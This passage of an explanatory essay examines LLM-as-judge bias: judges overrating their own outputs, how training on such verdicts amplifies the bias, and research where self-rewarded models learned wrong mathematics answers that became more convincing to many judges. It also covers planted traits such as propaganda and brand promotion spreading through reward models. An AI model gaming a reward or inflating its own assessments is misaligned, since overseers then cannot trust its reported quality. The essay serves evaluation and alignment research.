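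In the invented leaderboard, a 31.5% reduction would cut A's 15-point surplus to about 10 points, leaving A with a win rate of 60%, still wrongly ahead of C. The method also takes more computation, and Yang and colleagues did not report testing it on judges that underrate their own answers. If style influences all five verdicts, taking a majority of them won't remove its effect.

### Auditing a judge

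In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing model judges. The guidance recommends three kinds of check, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The first is to have a judge score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large variation suggests that the scoring instructions are too vague.

The second is to compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa. If 95 of 100 test answers are good, a judge that approves all of them will agree with the experts 95% of the time but catch no errors, and its kappa will be 0.

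A third way to reduce the error is to use several judges. Google suggests giving each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate evaluator, so that polished writing doesn't raise the scores for other criteria. It also recommends having at least two different models judge the same output and looking for disagreement.

According to the guidance, judges may overrate their own and related models' outputs, but none of the checks Lagonsin describes measures this directly. A judge can overrate its own text by the same amount in every run, and two related judges can agree on an inflated score. The comparison with human experts could reveal the problem if the test set included the judge's own answers and the auditor reported the error rate for them separately. Adding equally bad answers by other models, as Roytburg and colleagues did, would show whether the judge was lenient toward its own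 mistakes or toward mistakes in general. Yang and colleagues advise repeating these measurements from time to time, because a judge's behavior can change when its developer releases a new version.

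## What happens when a model's verdicts are used in training

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the judge's bias can change what the model writes. In an evaluation, a biased judge can misrank models but doesn't change them. During training, the model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The next round starts from the changed model, so its answers include more of whatever the judge scored highly before.

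Developers use a model's feedback in three main ways. In self-refinement, a model criticizes its own answer and rewrites it. Its parameters don't change, so the effect ends with that answer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace or supplement human ones, and the judge is often a separate model that stays fixed during training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats Constitutional AI as a special form of this method, in which models critique and revise their outputs according to written principles. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes and judges, so each round can change both its writing and its verdicts.

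### How training enlarges a small bonus

A common way to train on rewards is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is

average of r(y) − b · KL(p, p0).

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and p0(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the model writes y before and after training. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The number b sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that maximize this objective are

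p(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y) / b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. If the judge is biased, r(y) is the answer's true quality plus a bias term.

Suppose a model writes two equally good answers with a probability of 50% each, and the judge gives one of them a bonus of 0.2. Suppose also that b, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the model at the start of the round, is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the favored answer by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, so its probability rises to 88%. A second round that starts from the trained model multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, raising the probability to 98%. If the second round instead penalized drift from the original model, the probability would stay at 88%.

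Training can also make the favored answer more likely when it is the worse one. If its true quality is 0.1 lower, it still has a net advantage of 0.1, and one round raises its probability to 73%. A bonus of 0.02 between equally good answers raises the probability to only 55% in one round, but to 88% after ten. The formula assumes that training runs to completion, and real training often stops sooner. Some developers also leave out the penalty, so only the length of the training limits the drift.

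### When the bonus cancels out

A judge that adds the same bonus to every answer its model writes does no harm if training compares only those answers. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both Z and every term in the formula by exp(c / b), so the factors cancel. Methods that learn from pairs of answers use only the difference between two rewards, so the constant drops out. Other methods remove it by subtracting the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. Scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and adding a bonus of 0.2 to each score first gives the same result.

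A model can learn from a judge that overrates it. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B answer difficult medical questions. Qwen gave its own answers an average score of 0.288, nearly twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. Kimi-K2 gave the same answers 0.250, so most of the overrating was not specific to Qwen judging its own work. Training on its own scores still greatly improved Qwen's answers.

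The bonus doesn't cancel out at the top of a scale. If it lifts a good answer and a very good one to the maximum of 5 points, both get the same score. This loses information about which answer is better, but it doesn't push the model toward worse answers.

Self-preference also matters when training compares answers from several models. A judge that favors its own answers will push the model being trained toward the judge's habits, and perhaps toward those of models trained on the judge's text. A judge can also push the model away from its habits, since nine of the 20 judges tested by Yang and colleagues tended to choose other models' answers. If some of the answers are written by humans, a judge's general preference for model-written text may matter more than self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes the data behind *AI–AI Bias* and reports no detectable extra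 preference for text from the judge's own model.

When all the answers come from one model, harm requires a bias that varies among them. A judge might favor the model's most typical answers, for example. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) includes a version of self-rewarding in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer. With b = 1, the formula becomes

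p(y) = p0(y)² / Z,

so each round squares the odds. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This helps when the more common answer is right. When it is wrong, the model becomes more consistent in its mistake. Real judges are not this simple, but any judge that favors text it can predict easily will push in the same direction.

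### Self-refinement

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of what can happen when models repeatedly judge their own work. Six models translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, then revised their translations over ten rounds, listing the errors each time. A model kept a new version only if it scored that version higher. Scores ran from −25 to 0, and the researchers measured how far a model's score for its own translation exceeded an independent score.

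In one example, the correct translation was about mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first version described healthy rats developing diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater gave it −11. After two rewrites, the sentence still described the animals developing diabetes. The human score was again −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

A graduate student checked 50 Yoruba translations per model before refinement and 50 after ten rounds. GPT-4 overrated its translations by an average of 8.06 points before refinement and 14.6 after. Gemini's average rose from 9.62 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's rose from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations became more fluent, but their overall quality did not measurably improve.

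Picking the translation with the highest score would produce some of this increase even if the judge were right on average. Suppose a judge's scores are off by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and it chooses among equally good translations. It will probably pick one it overrated, by about 3 points on average with four candidates and 6 points with 32. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when models sampled several translations and picked the one they scored highest. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.75 points and its top choice of 32 by 20.9.

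Selection can't explain why the models overrated their translations before the first rewrite. Ordinary judging error might explain it if the models were weak in those languages. Xu and colleagues also had models paraphrase another system's translations. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, but all three models tested gave the paraphrases higher scores relative to their quality. This suggests the models favored their own phrasing, although they may also have missed errors introduced by the paraphrasing.

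Feedback from an outside system that could see the correct translation reduced the overrating, and the translations improved. Outside information seems to matter for self-correction in general. Guey and Bougault cite earlier surveys that found no consensus that models can reliably fix their mistakes without it.

### Rewarding confident mistakes

Self-rewarding training can reinforce a model's confident errors. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in mathematics. One common method has a model answer a question many times and treats its most frequent answer as correct. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts give the wrong answer 12, four give the right answer 15, and two give other wrong answers. The method rewards all ten attempts that gave 12 and none that gave 15. The more confident the model is in its mistake, the more wrong attempts the method rewards.

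A softer rule gives each attempt a reward equal to its answer's share of the attempts, here 0.63 for the answer 12 and 0.25 for the answer 15. The right answer, 15, then gets some reward, but the wrong one still gets more.

Tan and colleagues studied such errors in isolation by training a small model on arithmetic and adding controlled errors to otherwise correct rewards. Larger errors lowered the accuracy the model reached, and very large ones made training collapse. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. A false reward trains the model toward a wrong answer, while a missed reward only weakens its training toward a right one.

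They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem:

| Source of the reward | Share of attempts that were right | Problems solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdicts as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority of the model's own answers | 33.0% | 47.1% |
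| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Ensemble of two versions | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training the model on its own verdicts as a judge cut its accuracy almost in half. The other self-rewarding methods raised its accuracy on a typical attempt, but with eight attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training. One would expect this if training made the model repeat its usual answers and give up less common ones, some of which were right.

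The researchers' remedy is an ensemble of two versions of the model. Each version answers a question eight times, and the method averages each answer's share across the two. If one version gives a certain wrong answer in six attempts and the other in two, that answer's share is 50% instead of the 75% from the first version alone. The method relies on the majority answer when the ensemble is confident and on each answer's share when it is not. It also uses disagreement to decide which attempts to train on. The two versions train on different questions, which helps keep them from becoming too alike, and the researchers merge them at the end.

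This brought the model within 1.4 points of one trained with an answer key. But two versions can still agree on a mistake. On questions where the ensemble's majority was wrong, the average error in the reward was about 50%, compared with 66% without selecting attempts.

### Answers that convince many judges

A model's reward can rise during training without its answers becoming more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems without written reasoning and then judge its own answers. Zhou trained the model on pairs of answers it had accepted and rejected, and checked accuracy against an answer key that was not used in training. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

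Zhou then showed the model's wrong answers to other judges. The table shows how many they accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, which wrote the answers | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Judges from all three families, when all must agree | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers, so the training made the mistakes look more plausible to models in general and did not just exploit the model's preference for its own text. Using the same training method to reward answers that matched the answer key raised accuracy slightly and did not inflate the judge's verdicts.

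Panels of judges helped little here, although Tan and colleagues' ensemble helped a great deal, probably because its two versions solved each problem themselves, while Zhou's judges assessed an answer they were shown. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, down from 71.9%. Training with this kind of verdict prevented the inflation.

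That remedy depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so it can't wrongly accept answers at a higher rate than it makes errors itself. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of these problems when it reasoned, while the writer, which had to answer without reasoning, got only about 20% right. A judge that solved 40% would offer much weaker protection.

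The possible inflation also depends on how many wrong answers there are:

share accepted − share correct ≤ 1 − share correct.

When accuracy is 20%, the judge can overstate it by at most 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of about 74. When the model could write out its reasoning, it solved 84% of a related set of problems, and the gap after training was 9 points.

Inflated scores can be avoided even as the model being trained changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a judge adjusted so that its stated probabilities matched how often answers were right. In training runs of 25,600 answers each, the average reward it gave a small model never exceeded that model's true accuracy.

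### Traits that accompany good answers

Training can also strengthen a trait that the judge doesn't favor, if the trait tends to appear in good answers. To demonstrate this, Hahm and colleagues trained a model so that its better answers usually contained the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. The judge, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had otherwise similar content, it chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time.

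A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings, which came without reasons, couldn't distinguish the effect of the word from the effect of the quality that accompanied it. In pairs of similar answers, it gave the one with the word a higher reward 76.9% of the time. Training on that reward raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4% to nearly 100%. When the researchers removed the link between the word and quality, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers did not make the word more common. With a weak link, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 raised the word's share from 11.0% to 33.2%.

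The same process amplified more serious biases, including political propaganda and promotion of particular brands. Methods meant to make reward models more reliable either failed to stop this amplification or also slowed the improvement in quality. Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

Training on a judge's verdicts could strengthen a model's characteristic style even if the judge were indifferent to authorship and style. This would happen if the model's best answers also tended to be the most typical of that style. A stronger style after training is therefore weak evidence that the judge favored its own writing.

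### The case for self-judging

Human verdicts are expensive, and a fixed judge can't improve along with the model it is training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed training a model on its own verdicts, partly to remove these limits. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. For each new question, the model then wrote four answers and scored each one three times from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair, unless their scores tied.

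After two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.94% to 20.44%. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later versions' answers.

The model's answers more than doubled in length, which may have led GPT-4 to rate them more highly. The model improved less in mathematics, coding and reasoning than in other subjects, and its accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The scoring instructions also gave a point to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the reward explicitly favored one style.

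Ye and colleagues later reported much larger gains with detailed criteria. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical questions from a physician-annotated benchmark. Each question had its own list of criteria, about 11 on average, and the model judged whether its answers met each one. When GPT-4.1 graded the model on a harder set of questions, its score rose from 0.147 before training to 0.500 after. When a fixed copy of the original model did the judging during training instead, the score reached only 0.446. The model's ability to grade did not decline during training, but its answers became less concise and less readable.

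Medical criteria give the judge information that it lacks when it checks a mathematics answer without a key. If a criterion says that an answer must tell the patient to seek emergency care, the judge only has to look for that advice, not decide whether the patient needs it. This may be why self-judging worked so well for Ye and colleagues and so badly in the mathematics experiments. Ansari and colleagues conclude that better criteria are not an effective way to control self-preference. Their conclusion applies most directly to comparisons between different models, where a general bonus for the judge's own answers does not cancel out.

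*Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters learned nearly as well from its own judgments as from those of much larger models on four benchmarks. The benchmarks included medical and scientific questions.

Developers can also combine self-judging with rewards that a program can check. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to fix software. Tests determined whether each attempt passed, and the model ranked its failed attempts by how much useful progress they had made. Without the ranking, a group of attempts that all failed would give the model nothing to learn from. A passing attempt earned 1 point and a failed one between −0.15 and 0.15, so bias in the model's verdicts could not put a failure ahead of a success.

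With this addition, Qwen3-14B fixed 34.7% of the problems in a standard test set, compared with 32.1% when it learned from the tests alone. The gain for Qwen3-32B was smaller, from 34.4% to 35.5%, and within the variation between evaluation runs. Random rewards of the same size did not produce these gains, so the model's rankings seem to have carried information. The judge could also see a reference solution that the writer could not, another advantage over a judge working alone.

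*J-Zero* (2026) describes a way to train the judge itself without using its own verdicts as labels. Some training pairs contain one answer from a single attempt and another that the same model produced after dividing the task into smaller parts. The method labels the second answer as better because of how the model produced it. Some of these labels may be wrong, but they don't depend on the judge's existing preferences.

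### Whether training increases self-preference

According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), self-rewarding training amplifies models' preference for their own outputs. The survey cites Xu and colleagues, but in their self-rewarding experiment, models only picked the best of several translations and did not train on them. The experiment also compared each model's scores with an independent measure of quality, so it shows that models overrated their own outputs, but not that they preferred them to equally good text by others.

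As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured a model's preference for its own outputs before and after self-rewarding training. Zhou's results come closest. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 25.5 points for the judge that had written them, compared with 15.4 for Gemma and 8.8 for Llama. Some of the training may therefore have fitted that judge's preferences. But Gemma's acceptance rate had less room to rise, and Zhou did not test whether the judge also became more likely to accept other models' wrong answers.

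A direct test would measure the surplus over the judge-error baseline both before and after training. Here are two invented outcomes:

| Wrong answers accepted | Before training | After, if the judge is more lenient to everyone | After, if self-preference has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Other models' | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Difference (points) | 10 | 10 | 25 |

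Training changes both how the model writes and how it judges. To separate these effects, the old and new versions should each judge answers written by both. If favoritism increased only for the newer answers, regardless of which version judged them, the model would have learned to write mistakes it finds more convincing. If the new version also favored the older answers more than the old version did, training would have changed how the model judges.
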